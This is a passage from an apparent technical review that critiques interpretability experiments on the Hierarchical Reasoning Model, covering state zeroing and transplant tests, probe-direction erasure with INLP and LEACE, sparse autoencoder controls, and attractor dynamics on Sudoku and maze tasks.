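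Results from swapping in states from another maze suggest the opposite. A swapped-in z_L ruined many paths from segment 4 on (at every tested segment, according to the appendix), while a swapped-in z_H did little harm until the end.

Both results make sense if HRM can replace a missing z_L but can't keep a misleading one from affecting later updates. When z_L is zeroed, the next update rebuilds it from z_H and the maze. A donor z_L brings in wrong information, which spreads to z_H. A donor z_H does little harm before the end, presumably because later updates correct it from z_L. But z_H is still active, since Miyanishi and Morimura found that disturbances it carries between cycles in the maze model fade more slowly than direct ones.

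Rodrigues and Kang infer that z_L carries the path in progress. But they report only that the paths became invalid, not that HRM drew the donor's path. Their probes also read wall positions from z_L with 100% accuracy. A donor z_L might therefore give the network the wrong wall positions rather than the wrong path, which would make it draw paths through walls.

Experimenters could settle this by choosing donor mazes with the same walls but a different start and goal. If HRM then output the donor's route, that route would have come from z_L.

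The freezing test is uninformative here because HRM has mostly solved the task before the freeze begins. The share of valid paths rose from about a quarter after segment 0 to 88.7% one segment later, then levelled off near 93%. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* likewise reports that successful runs nearly always find the solution in very early segments. Moving z_H in time also changed the share of valid paths by less than one percentage point.

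So the state that matters most in the middle of a run is z_H on Sudoku and z_L on mazes. The difference may come from the tasks or from chance in training, since Rodrigues and Kang tested only one checkpoint per task, each from a separately trained HRM. Ruling out chance would require training several networks on each task and checking whether the roles stay the same.

### What zeroing measures

The output layer reads z_H, so erasing z_H just before the answer must make the answer worse, whatever z_H did earlier. If the output layer had read the zeros directly, it would have given every cell the same symbol, which would get about 11% of Sudoku cells right and never produce a valid path.

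When HRM's high-level state, z_H, was set to zero in segment 15, the network still got 55.8% of Sudoku cells right and drew valid paths in 55% of mazes. It must therefore have updated z_H again before answering. Its Sudoku accuracy fell by 26 points because it couldn't fully restore the state in the time left.

The loss from zeroing z_H grows during a run partly because later damage leaves fewer segments for repair. Rodrigues and Kang attribute the growth to z_H holding a more complete solution, but their own results show that repair time must matter too. Replacing z_H in segment 15 with its value from segment 10 caused a loss of only 0.6 points, so z_H already held nearly the whole solution by segment 10. Yet the loss from zeroing it doubled between segments 12 and 15.

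A direct test would be to zero z_H in segment 15 and let the network run for several more segments. If accuracy recovered, most of the loss would have been due to lack of time.

Zeroing z_H in every segment also did less damage than zeroing it only in the last one (19.3 points against 26.0 on Sudoku, and 32.5 against 38.5 on mazes). This would be impossible if zeroing only subtracted a fixed contribution from z_H to the answer.

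One possible explanation is that z_L compensates. In an ordinary run, z_H holds the solution, so z_L doesn't need to. If z_H loses its contents in every segment, only z_L carries progress forward, and more of the solution may build up there, giving the last segment more to rebuild from.

Zeroing z_H only at the end may also disrupt the computation because a late z_L never occurs with an empty z_H in an ordinary run. Under repeated zeroing, z_L develops alongside an uninformative z_H throughout, as it does at the start of any run. Probing z_L for the solution in both kinds of run would help distinguish the explanations.

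Because of these effects, we can't infer from the size of a loss how much information a state held. On Sudoku, zeroing either state throughout reduced accuracy to 62.5%, although the two states behaved very differently in every other test. That accuracy is close to 61.9%, the best score Rodrigues and Kang obtained from a plain Transformer, which makes a single pass through its layers. The losses may be equal because HRM needs both states to improve its answer from one segment to the next, and without one of them it does about as well as a network that answers in a single pass.

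The effect of zeroing z_L is also hard to interpret. Freezing z_L had almost no effect on Sudoku performance, but zeroing it throughout seriously hurt performance. The network evidently didn't need the latest contents of z_L. It may have needed something that z_L acquires early and keeps, or the zeros themselves may have disrupted the network. HRM rescales its activations after every layer, so an all-zero state never occurs in an ordinary run.

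### States outside the normal range

Interventions often produce states unlike those a network produces naturally, and replacing a state with zeros is an extreme case. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined three widely used kinds of intervention on language models. All three produced states that differed from natural states more than natural states differ from each other.

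An altered state can be abnormal even if every number in it comes from a natural state. Suppose a network's natural states are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). If an experimenter combines the first number of the natural state (1, 0) with the second number of the natural state (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

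The same can happen with donor states in HRM. A donor z_H is normal for its own puzzle, but without the swap, it would never appear alongside another puzzle's z_L and clues.

Some abnormal states are harmless. If later layers use only the sum of two activations, adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other can't affect the answer. Other abnormal states activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are parts of a network that stay inactive on natural inputs. They constructed a small example:

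1. A network answers A if any of three units is active, and B otherwise.
2. Natural A inputs produce the state (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates the first or the second unit.
3. Natural B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), which activates none of the units.
4. An experimenter calculates the average difference between A states and B states, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds it to the first B state. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5).
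5. The network now answers A.

The third unit produced the answer A in this experiment, but no natural input activates that unit. It adds the first two numbers and subtracts the other two, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 here and never more than 0 on natural inputs. So the experiment does not show what makes the network answer A on natural inputs, although it seems to.

Replacing a state with an average is also risky. In this example, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). With Grant and colleagues' weights, it activates none of the units, so the network would answer B.

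An intervention may also appear harmless in one context and change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Ruling it out completely would require testing every context, which isn't feasible.

One of several remedies they discuss is to move an altered state to the nearest mixture of natural states before letting the network continue. In the example, this removes the switch from B to A, which shows that the result was false.

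When training is used to find which directions in a state to replace, another remedy is to penalize altered states that differ from the average of natural states with the intended properties. Grant and colleagues call this penalty the counterfactual latent loss. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to natural ones without reducing the intervention's accuracy. On artificial data, the penalty reduced the measured distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on classes left out of training.

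The penalty reduces the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it. Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell which abnormal states are harmful. They recommend reporting how far altered states lie from natural ones and repeating interventions in different contexts.

For HRM, experimenters could measure how far each altered pair of z_H and z_L lies from the pairs in ordinary runs. They could also take the transplanted state from a maze with the same walls, because it would fit the rest of the network better.

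### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they infer the parts of the mind from the effects of brain damage. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) illustrates the problem with a damaged knee. Someone with such a knee may walk normally but be unable to run, even though both use the knee, because running puts more strain on it.

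A double dissociation also requires the reverse case. If one patient has lost long-term memory but kept short-term memory, and another shows the opposite pattern, we can't explain both cases by saying that one kind of memory is more demanding. Researchers long regarded double dissociations as the best behavioural evidence for separate modules.

HRM's donor results show that training can make either z_H or z_L the more influential state. In segment 4, replacing z_H with a donor state lowered the score by 60.6 points on Sudoku and 0.8 on mazes, while replacing z_L lowered it by 2.3 points on Sudoku and 43.2 on mazes. This pattern resembles a double dissociation, but it does not show that a single HRM has separate parts for separate functions, because a different trained network performed each task.

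To show a double dissociation within one HRM, researchers would have to measure two abilities, such as choosing a route and drawing it without gaps, and find that disturbing z_H harms one more while disturbing z_L harms the other more. The maze results don't show this pattern, because zeroing z_H throughout did more harm than zeroing z_L on every measure that Rodrigues and Kang report, including whether the path connected the start to the goal.

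Even a double dissociation within one network wouldn't prove that the network has separate modules. Plaut showed this in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) with a network that pronounced written words through their meanings. It had no separate components for concrete and abstract words. One set of connections led from a word's letters towards its meaning, and recurrent connections then refined the meaning.

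Damage to the connections from the letters mainly harmed abstract words, while damage to the recurrent connections mainly harmed concrete ones. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning, so the recurrent connections helped them more and they depended less on those from the letters. Both types of word used both sets of connections.

Random damage at either site could also produce either deficit. Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network that connected letters directly to features of meaning. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections leading from the letters.

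Most of the damaged copies did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. A neuropsychologist who happened to examine one copy of each kind could wrongly infer two modules. Damage to the recurrent connections, by contrast, produced only deficits for concrete words, so a partial division of labour had emerged even in this simple network.

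Rodrigues and Kang avoided some of this uncertainty in their HRM experiments by changing a whole state instead of a random selection of connections, and by averaging the results over hundreds of puzzles. But they used only one trained network per task, which is like studying one patient for each.

The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation isn't a generally reliable way to reveal a system's structure. Researchers have to judge each case on its merits, alongside other evidence.

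Knowing that a system needs a part for a task can also mislead us about what that part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) removed transistors one at a time from a simulated 1970s microprocessor and checked whether it could still start three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors stopped only one game, because they perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that the game happens to need. Calling one of them the "Donkey Kong transistor" would therefore misdescribe what it does.

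Calling z_L the "path state" in the maze model could be misleading in the same way. Jonas and Kording suggest that their experiment would have been more informative if they could have isolated a single function of the chip. With HRM, researchers could disturb z_H in the same trained network on two kinds of Sudoku, those that need only simple deductions and those that also require trying out alternatives. If z_H has a special role in planning, disturbing it should harm performance more on the second kind, even after allowing for their greater difficulty.

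## Do the features that probes and autoencoders find drive the answer?

Replacing a whole state can show that a network depends on it, but not which information in the state matters. A more specific test removes one variable, such as whether a Sudoku digit clashes with another in its row, and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. If the network uses that variable, its answers should get worse.

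The test is reliable only if the removal takes out every copy of the variable and nothing else. If a copy remains in the state, the answers may not change even though the network uses the variable. Removing other information along with the variable may make the answers worse even though the network doesn't use the variable.

### Removing one direction

A linear probe responds only to how far a state extends along the probe's list of weights, *w*. Let *ŵ* be the same list scaled to length 1. Researchers can delete that part of the state by projection:

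z ← z − (z·*ŵ*)*ŵ*

Suppose the maze solver's slow state has two numbers per cell. Cells on the route average (1, 2) and other cells average (−1, −2). The second number varies a lot within each group, so a trained probe relies more on the first, and its direction is *ŵ* = (0.8, 0.6). For the average route cell, z·*ŵ* is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2. Projection subtracts 2*ŵ* = (1.6, 1.2), which leaves (−0.6, 0.8). The average for the other cells becomes (0.6, −0.8).

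Projection guarantees only that the old probe will fail, because it now gives every cell the same score. The two groups still have different averages, so a new probe could partly tell them apart.

### Removing directions until probes fail

One remedy is to train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat until new probes do no better than always guessing the most common class. This is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used it in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) to find out which grammatical properties the language model BERT relies on when it predicts words. They removed a property from BERT's final activations, ran the output layer on what remained, and counted how many words BERT still predicted correctly. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

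Before any removal, BERT got about 94% of the words right. It could see the words in this test, which explains the high score.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
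| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. This is good evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information. Probes could also detect where phrases start, with 85.1% accuracy against a majority-class rate of 59.3%, yet removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much BERT's accuracy would fall when a property was removed.

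The random control also shows when a test has become uninformative. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing any 738 of them ruins its predictions.

As another control for correlated information, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the true labels back after the removal and retrained the output layer. With the coarse parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, so losing that property was enough to explain the damage, although the retraining itself also added a few points. With grammatical relations, accuracy reached only 73.8%, so the procedure must have removed other useful information.

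Such a result applies only to the part of the network where the researchers intervened. Removing information about phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers made it somewhat worse at predicting hidden words. BERT may use the boundaries in those layers and no longer use them by the final layer.

### Erasing a variable in one step

*LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) gives a more exact method, based on a proof of when linear probes must fail. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average state. In the two-number example, the class averages differ along (1, 2), but the probe's direction is (0.8, 0.6). Removing the probe's direction therefore leaves the averages different, while removing (1, 2) moves both to (0, 0).

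Their eraser, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the states as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average state. W rescales the centred state so that every direction has equal variance, P keeps only the part that varies with the variable, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE then subtracts the result from the original state. According to *MidSteer* (2026), erasing a concept by removing a simple steering direction is a special case of LEACE, and the two give the same result if the states average zero and their components are uncorrelated with equal variance.

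*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction from the rescaled state when the variable has two values. So removing one direction can be enough, if it is the right one. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and a probe could still beat the majority-class rate.

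The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses parts of speech. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. INLP removed hundreds of dimensions, so the damage at layer 6 may have had little to do with parts of speech.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so later layers may still recover the variable nonlinearly. It also concerns average loss, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can still rank the classes. Suppose a score is −1, −1 and 2 for the three cells on the route and 0 for every other cell. The route cells and the other cells both average 0, but two of the three route cells score below all the others.

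Later layers can also rebuild a removed variable from the information that remains. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from each of BERT's first seven layers in turn and trained new probes on the later layers. These probes' accuracy was only 6 to 13 points lower than without the removal.

Belrose and colleagues therefore erased part-of-speech information at every layer, from first to last, fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers had already changed. In a LLaMA language model with 7 billion weights, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser raised it to 3.24, which would have exaggerated the model's reliance on parts of speech. So when a network depends on a variable, erasing it thoroughly can raise the error clearly more than erasing random subspaces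 does.

### Why did removing HRM's probe directions change so little?

Rodrigues and Kang used simple projection to delete HRM's probe directions. This barely changed the answers on Sudoku and mazes, and neither did deleting random directions. The evidence supports their conclusion that HRM doesn't depend on these directions, but it is harder to tell whether HRM depends on the variables the probes decode.

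HRM may not use the features that probes and autoencoders find. A signal that marks which digits clash could be a by-product, and HRM could improve its digits without using it.

The state may also hold the same information along other directions, so that removing one of 512 leaves the variable readable. Results from Rodrigues and Kang make this likely. When they retrained a Sudoku probe with a different random seed, the new direction had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.71 with the old one, so deleting one leaves about 70% of the other's length. On mazes, probes for dead ends in the high-level state scored 83.5%, but their directions were no more similar across seeds than random directions are. Unless a constant guess would have scored as well, the variable must be readable along many directions in the state.

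Alternatively, the probe may have found a correlate that HRM does not use, while HRM uses the variable itself in a form the probe did not detect. On Sudoku, one candidate is whether a cell is a clue, since clues are less likely to be wrong. But the clue probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to those of the clash probes, with cosines of 0.16 to 0.18, which suggests that the clash probes did not mainly detect clues. They could still have detected another correlate, such as how often a digit had recently changed.

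The next update may also restore the variable from the other state or from the puzzle, as seems to happen when z_L is zeroed on mazes.

Training new probes after the removal would separate most of these explanations, but Rodrigues and Kang do not report doing so. The possible outcomes are:

| New probe right after removal | New probe after the next update | Effect on answers | Likely explanation |
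|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | None | The state also held the variable along other directions |
| Fails | Succeeds | None | HRM rebuilt the variable |
| Fails | Fails | None | HRM doesn't need the variable in a linearly readable form |
| Fails | Either | Worse than random removal | HRM uses the variable, or something removed with it |

LEACE would work better for this than the probe's own direction, and fitting an eraser after each update in turn would stop HRM from rebuilding the variable in a form that linear probes can read. To rule out correlates, researchers could test the probe on puzzles where the variable and the suspected correlate don't vary together.

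The experiment also needs a deletion that should ruin the answer, for comparison. HRM's output layer reads about ten directions of z_H, so deleting those just before the answer has to ruin it. Deleting them one segment earlier would show how quickly HRM recovers from damage of this size, and therefore how large an effect the test could have detected.

### Sparse autoencoders on HRM

Probes look only for variables that researchers have thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its own list of features from recorded states. It rests on the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, because only a few are active at once. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, the autoencoder approximates each state *x* as a sum:

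*x̂* = *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a feature's direction, each *a* is how active that feature is, and *b* is a fixed list of numbers. An encoder computes the activations from the state, and a decoder adds up the directions. Training reduces the following quantity:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets its strength.

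Rodrigues and Kang trained SAEs on HRM's activations and settled on a dictionary of 2,048 features. During a run, they encoded the state, set either the 50 features with the largest activations or 50 random features to zero, decoded the result and let HRM continue. If a few important features drove the answer, removing the top 50 should have done more harm than removing 50 at random.

To test whether HRM's shortened gradient prevented such features from forming, they also trained two models from scratch on Sudoku, one with that gradient and one with backpropagation through time (BPTT), which runs the gradient back through every update in a segment. The table shows the percentage-point change in correct Sudoku cells, valid maze paths or correct ARC-AGI-2 colours.

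| Network and task | Top 50 features removed | Random 50 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Released HRM, Sudoku | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Released HRM, mazes | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| Fine-tuned HRM, ARC-AGI-2 | +1.27 | +1.28 |
| New HRM, usual gradient, Sudoku | −1.59 | −1.37 |
| New HRM, BPTT, Sudoku | −29.64 | −29.63 |

None of the differences between top and random features was statistically significant. The appendix gives −3.42 instead of −3.40 for random features on Sudoku, which doesn't affect this result. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM's computation is distributed across its states rather than concentrated in a small set of features, and that the shortened gradient is not the cause.

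### A missing control

Each figure in the table compares an altered run with an untouched one. The alteration removed 50 features and also replaced HRM's state with the autoencoder's imperfect copy. The copy alone could change the answers. Rodrigues and Kang report no run, in the main text or the appendix, that used the copy without removing features.

If reconstruction alone lowers the Sudoku score by 3.3 points, the top 50 features account for about 0.3 points and the random 50 for about 0.1, so neither set matters much. If reconstruction has no effect, each set accounts for more than 3 points. The top and random features have nearly equal effects in both cases, at least if the effects simply add up. But this would suggest distributed computation only in the second case, where important features would be spread throughout the dictionary.

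Several details suggest that reconstruction accounts for much of the change:

- Of the 2,048 features, 704 were never active and another 1,095 were active less than 0.1% of the time. If the random sets came from the whole dictionary, a typical set of 50 contained only about six features that were active more often than that. It is hard to see how removing those six could do as much harm as removing the 50 most active ones.
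- On ARC-AGI-2, removing features *improved* the answers, and by almost exactly the same amount for both sets.
- On Sudoku, removing the top 32 features cost 12.12 points, more than three times as much as removing the top 50. The random sets followed the same pattern, at 12.37 points for 32 features and 3.42 for 50. Something common to both conditions seems to have produced most of the loss.

The missing control also affects two other comparisons. Rodrigues and Kang say that removing SAE features does more damage than removing probe directions, but only the SAE experiment used a reconstructed state. They also say that BPTT increases the causal effect of the features. The loss of nearly 30 points could equally have occurred because the autoencoder reconstructed the BPTT model's states less accurately, or because this model was more sensitive to reconstruction errors.

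One result does favour the top features. Removing the top 16 lowered the Sudoku score by 3.08 points, compared with 2.13 for 16 random features. The 0.95-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0003), even allowing for the four set sizes tested. It disappeared with larger sets, so it is only weak evidence that a small group of features matters more than the rest.

### Large features and important features

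Ranking features by activation size may also have picked the wrong ones. Suppose one feature has an activation of 10 in every cell of every puzzle, and another is 1 if the digit is a 3 and 0 if it is a 5. The constant feature ranks far higher, though it carries no information about the puzzle. Ranking by effect would mean removing each feature separately and measuring the change in the answer, or estimating that change from the gradient. Rodrigues and Kang acknowledge that activation size may be the wrong criterion and propose ranking by estimated effect as future work.

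Miyanishi and Morimura ranked SAE features by the effect of removing them, in both HRM and the Tiny Recursive Model. Removing one feature from HRM mainly affected a pair of corridors in a maze, and removing another mainly affected a pair of boxes in a Sudoku. This suggests that at least some of HRM's features have fairly specific functions. The experiment measured where each feature acted, but it didn't test whether a few features account for most of the answer. Miyanishi and Morimura also warn that removing features one at a time may miss their combined effects.

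Rodrigues and Kang also checked whether individual features matched variables such as "this digit is correct" or "this digit breaks the box rule". They called a feature specialised if its correlation with one variable was more than twice its correlation with any other. No feature met this standard. The feature that correlated best with box violations had a correlation of 0.41 with them and 0.40 with another variable. However, the test is hard to pass when the variables overlap. For example, two equal digits side by side in a box also break the row rule, so even a feature that tracked box violations perfectly might fail.

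### What autoencoders find in random networks

An autoencoder may also fail to find a compact set of features when one exists. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial states made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. If HRM's autoencoder did as badly, it could have split one important feature across many dictionary entries, and removing any 50 of them might have had little effect.

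The features in the dictionary also depend on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on a language model and changed only the seed. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features, the SAEs shared only 30% of them. SAEs with a sparsity penalty like the one above varied less between seeds than a newer design that allows only a fixed number of active features. Even so, researchers should repeat the HRM experiment with several autoencoders before drawing conclusions about which features matter.

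Standard quality scores do not reveal these problems. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs on real language models with versions whose directions or activation patterns stayed at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of whether changing features produces precise edits to the model's output, so random directions can pass even a test based on intervention.

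In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network instead of the autoencoder. They trained SAEs on language models of up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. They then had another language model describe each feature, and measured how well the description predicted when the feature was active. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were often similar. The random networks had learned nothing, so their features must have reflected structure in the text or in the architecture.

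The features did differ. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they were more abstract, whereas features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) likewise found only a small similarity between features from a trained language model and those from a randomised copy.

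These results come from text, where each word is rare and a feature for a single word is easy to describe. Results may differ for puzzle grids. Heap and colleagues cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess than in random ones. An untrained HRM would therefore be a useful comparison for features such as those that affect corridors and boxes.

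## Do the two states behave as planner and worker?

If z_H plans and z_L works out the details, the two states should change differently while HRM runs. z_L should finish a piece of work while the plan stays fixed, then start on the next piece when z_H updates. A change to the plan should affect much of the puzzle, while a change to a detail should stay near where it began.

### Does z_L settle within each cycle?

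When an ordinary recurrent network repeats its update, its state tends to approach a fixed value, and further updates then achieve little. Wang and colleagues designed HRM to avoid this through what they call hierarchical convergence. While z_H stays fixed, z_L should settle at an equilibrium that depends on z_H. The next z_H update moves that equilibrium, so z_L starts converging again. On this account, the high-level module "directs the overall problem-solving strategy", and the low-level module carries out the search that each step needs.

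An example in which each state is a single number shows the expected pattern. Suppose each low-level update replaces z_L with 0.5z_L + z_H. If z_H is 1 and z_L starts at 0, z_L becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. The changes shrink from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. If z_H then rises to 3, z_L approaches 6 instead, and its next change jumps to 2.125.

Wang and colleagues plotted the size of these changes, which they call forward residuals, for an HRM trained on their full set of Sudokus. The changes in z_L shrank within each cycle and jumped after each z_H update, while those in z_H shrank steadily. In an ordinary recurrent network, the changes soon fell close to zero, so the plots support the claim that HRM stays active for longer.

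They are much weaker evidence that z_H plans. In the example, z_L jumps because z_H has changed, so a z_H that stored only a draft answer would produce the same pattern. Researchers could check this by replacing each z_H update with a random change of the same size. If the plot of z_L looked the same, it would not be evidence that z_H holds a strategy.

Jolicoeur-Martineau doubts that z_L settles in practice. She observes that even in the plotted run, which was much longer than usual, the changes in z_L approached zero only after many cycles and remained significantly above it. After the first update of a cycle, z_L was still very far from settled. This is a problem for both the planner-and-worker account and HRM's shortened gradient. In the single-number example, HRM's usual two updates per cycle take z_L to 1.5, still a quarter of the original distance from equilibrium.

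Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, make a different prediction. They rewrite HRM's update rules as differential equations:

dz_L/dt = f_L(z_L, z_H + *x*) − z_L

dz_H/dt = (f_H(z_H, z_L) − z_H) / *T*

These have the same form as the rule for the neurons in Yamashita and Tani's robot, with time constants of 1 and *T*. Es'kin and Smorkalov argue that z_L should oscillate near a solution. If one update moves it away from its equilibrium, the next should bring it back to about where it was. With an even number of z_L updates per cycle, each z_H update would use nearly the same z_L. They suggest this is why TRM works best with an even number.

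This argument comes from the equations, and it conflicts with hierarchical convergence because z_L would keep changing after z_H had settled. Recording z_L after every update would show which account is right. If z_L settles, successive values should get closer together. If it oscillates, values two updates apart should be close while successive values stay apart.

### Correct answers that HRM then spoils

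In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu tested for stability on a larger scale. They treated a whole segment as one update of a single combined state and checked whether HRM kept correct answers unchanged. It kept them unchanged on very hard Sudokus like those in its training data.

They then took completed Sudokus and blanked out one row, or even one cell. HRM reached and kept the correct answer on only about 75% of these puzzles. On many of the others, it solved the puzzle within a segment or two and then changed correct digits to wrong ones. On a few, it never found the solution even though only one cell was empty. HRM's design lets it overwrite the clues, so it can get even a nearly complete grid wrong.

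Ren and Liu trace the problem to training, where the shortened gradient trains every segment to solve a very hard puzzle by itself, so the network gets little practice at finishing grids that are almost complete. When they added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with more cells filled in, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared and accuracy on the hard ones rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. The instability therefore came from the training data and method rather than from having two levels. But the failures show that the original HRM had not learned a general procedure for working out what remains to be done and then doing it.

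### Lingering near a wrong answer

Ren and Liu found that HRM's loss on a single puzzle drops quickly at first, stays level for many segments, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never reaches it. The sudden drops come at different times on different puzzles, so the loss averaged over many puzzles falls smoothly from segment to segment, as if HRM were improving its answer step by step.

To see what happened during the level stretches, they plotted each run along the two directions in which the state varied most. The runs fell into four groups:

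- The state reaches the solution within the first few segments.
- It lingers near one point for many segments, then leaps to the solution.
- It wanders or oscillates without settling.
- It settles at a point that gives a wrong answer, and stays there.

For one puzzle in the second group, Ren and Liu restarted HRM from many positions in this plane. It reached the solution in one or two segments when it started nearer to the correct point, but took many segments or never reached it when it started nearer to the wrong point. Both points are attractors, meaning that the updates pull nearby states towards them.

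The wrong attractors may persist because they look nearly right. Ren and Liu counted the surplus digits in each row, column and box of an answer, so that a row with three 5s adds 2 to the total. This total was at a shallow local minimum at a wrong attractor. It rose slightly along a straight line to the correct attractor before falling to zero, so the state would have to pass through answers with more conflicts to get there. They caution that it is premature to say HRM is minimising this count.

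They call this behaviour "guessing", and they exploited it by giving HRM more guesses. They ran each puzzle again with its digits relabelled, for instance by swapping all the 3s and 7s, and used up to ten checkpoints from the same training run. They discarded runs that HRM's halting mechanism did not stop in time and took a majority vote among the rest.

| Method | Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved |
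|---|---|
| Original HRM | 55.0% |
| Ten checkpoints | 64.2% |
| Relabelled digits | 73.2% |
| Both | 85.4% |
| Both, plus easier puzzles in training | 96.9% |

Using ten checkpoints raised the maze score from 74.5% to 92.1%, but swapping the start and goal raised it only to 76.7%. Wrong attractors were rarer on mazes, and most failures came from instability.

The sudden drops and the benefit of extra attempts don't by themselves rule out an orderly search. A program that tries digits and backtracks from dead ends can also seem to make no progress until it finds the right branch. If it has a time limit, relabelling the digits will help it too, because it will try them in a different order. Discarding the runs that did not halt may also account for some of the improvement. The better evidence against a search is that the state stays near one point for many segments, since a backtracking program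 would keep moving through different partial solutions.

Because Ren and Liu merged the two levels, their experiments can't show directly which state is stuck. Their appendix describes an HRM that resets z_L at the start of every segment, although Wang and colleagues carry both states over. If z_L is reset each time, only z_H can hold the network near a wrong answer. The donor experiments on Sudoku, in which HRM failed to recover from another puzzle's z_H, also point to z_H. A stored answer would persist like this, but a useful planner should drop a plan that has stopped making progress.

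TRM seems to behave similarly. According to *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, it reaches a tentative answer early when solving a Sudoku, and then the activations of its autoencoder features become nearly periodic and mostly stabilise that answer instead of improving it. The result of a run depends on its starting point.

Es'kin and Smorkalov tried to build better attractors through training. They penalised the squared difference between z_H and f_H(z_H, z_L), which is zero when another update would leave z_H unchanged. They also added a penalty based on the first condition of a standard stability test, which is necessary but not sufficient for stability. Their model, with 5 million weights, solved 93.7% of Sudoku-Extreme. They made several other changes, such as adding noise to the states, so the score does not show how much stability contributed.

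### How far does a disturbance spread?

To compare the reach of the two states, Miyanishi and Morimura defined a measure called interaction locality. They add random noise to one cell's activations, let the network continue, and compare the result with an undisturbed run. Let *A*[*u*, *v*] be the size of the change at cell *u* after a disturbance at cell *v*. The locality of the disturbance is:

*L*(*v*) = (sum of *A*[*u*, *v*] over cells *u* near *v*) / (sum of *A*[*u*, *v*] over all cells *u*)

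In a maze, "near" means at most one step away along the path. In a Sudoku it means in the same box, and in an ARC-AGI grid it means in the same connected object of one colour.

Suppose a maze's path has ten cells and we disturb the fifth. Its activations change by 4, those of its two neighbours by 1 each, and those of the other seven cells by 2 in total. The locality is the share of the total change that falls on the disturbed cell and its neighbours, which is 6/8, or 0.75. The baseline is 3/10, or 0.3, which is what the locality would be if the change were spread evenly along the path.

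If z_H held a global plan and z_L held local details, disturbances within z_H should score lower than those within z_L. Miyanishi and Morimura tested the released HRM and TRM models and found that z_H was at least as local as z_L in all six combinations of model and task. The table gives the scores for z_H.

| Model and task | Puzzles | Baseline | Locality within z_H |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, mazes | 50 | 0.026 | 0.373 |
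| HRM, Sudoku | 30 | 0.111 | 0.374 |
| HRM, ARC-AGI-2 | 30 | 0.384 | 0.619 |
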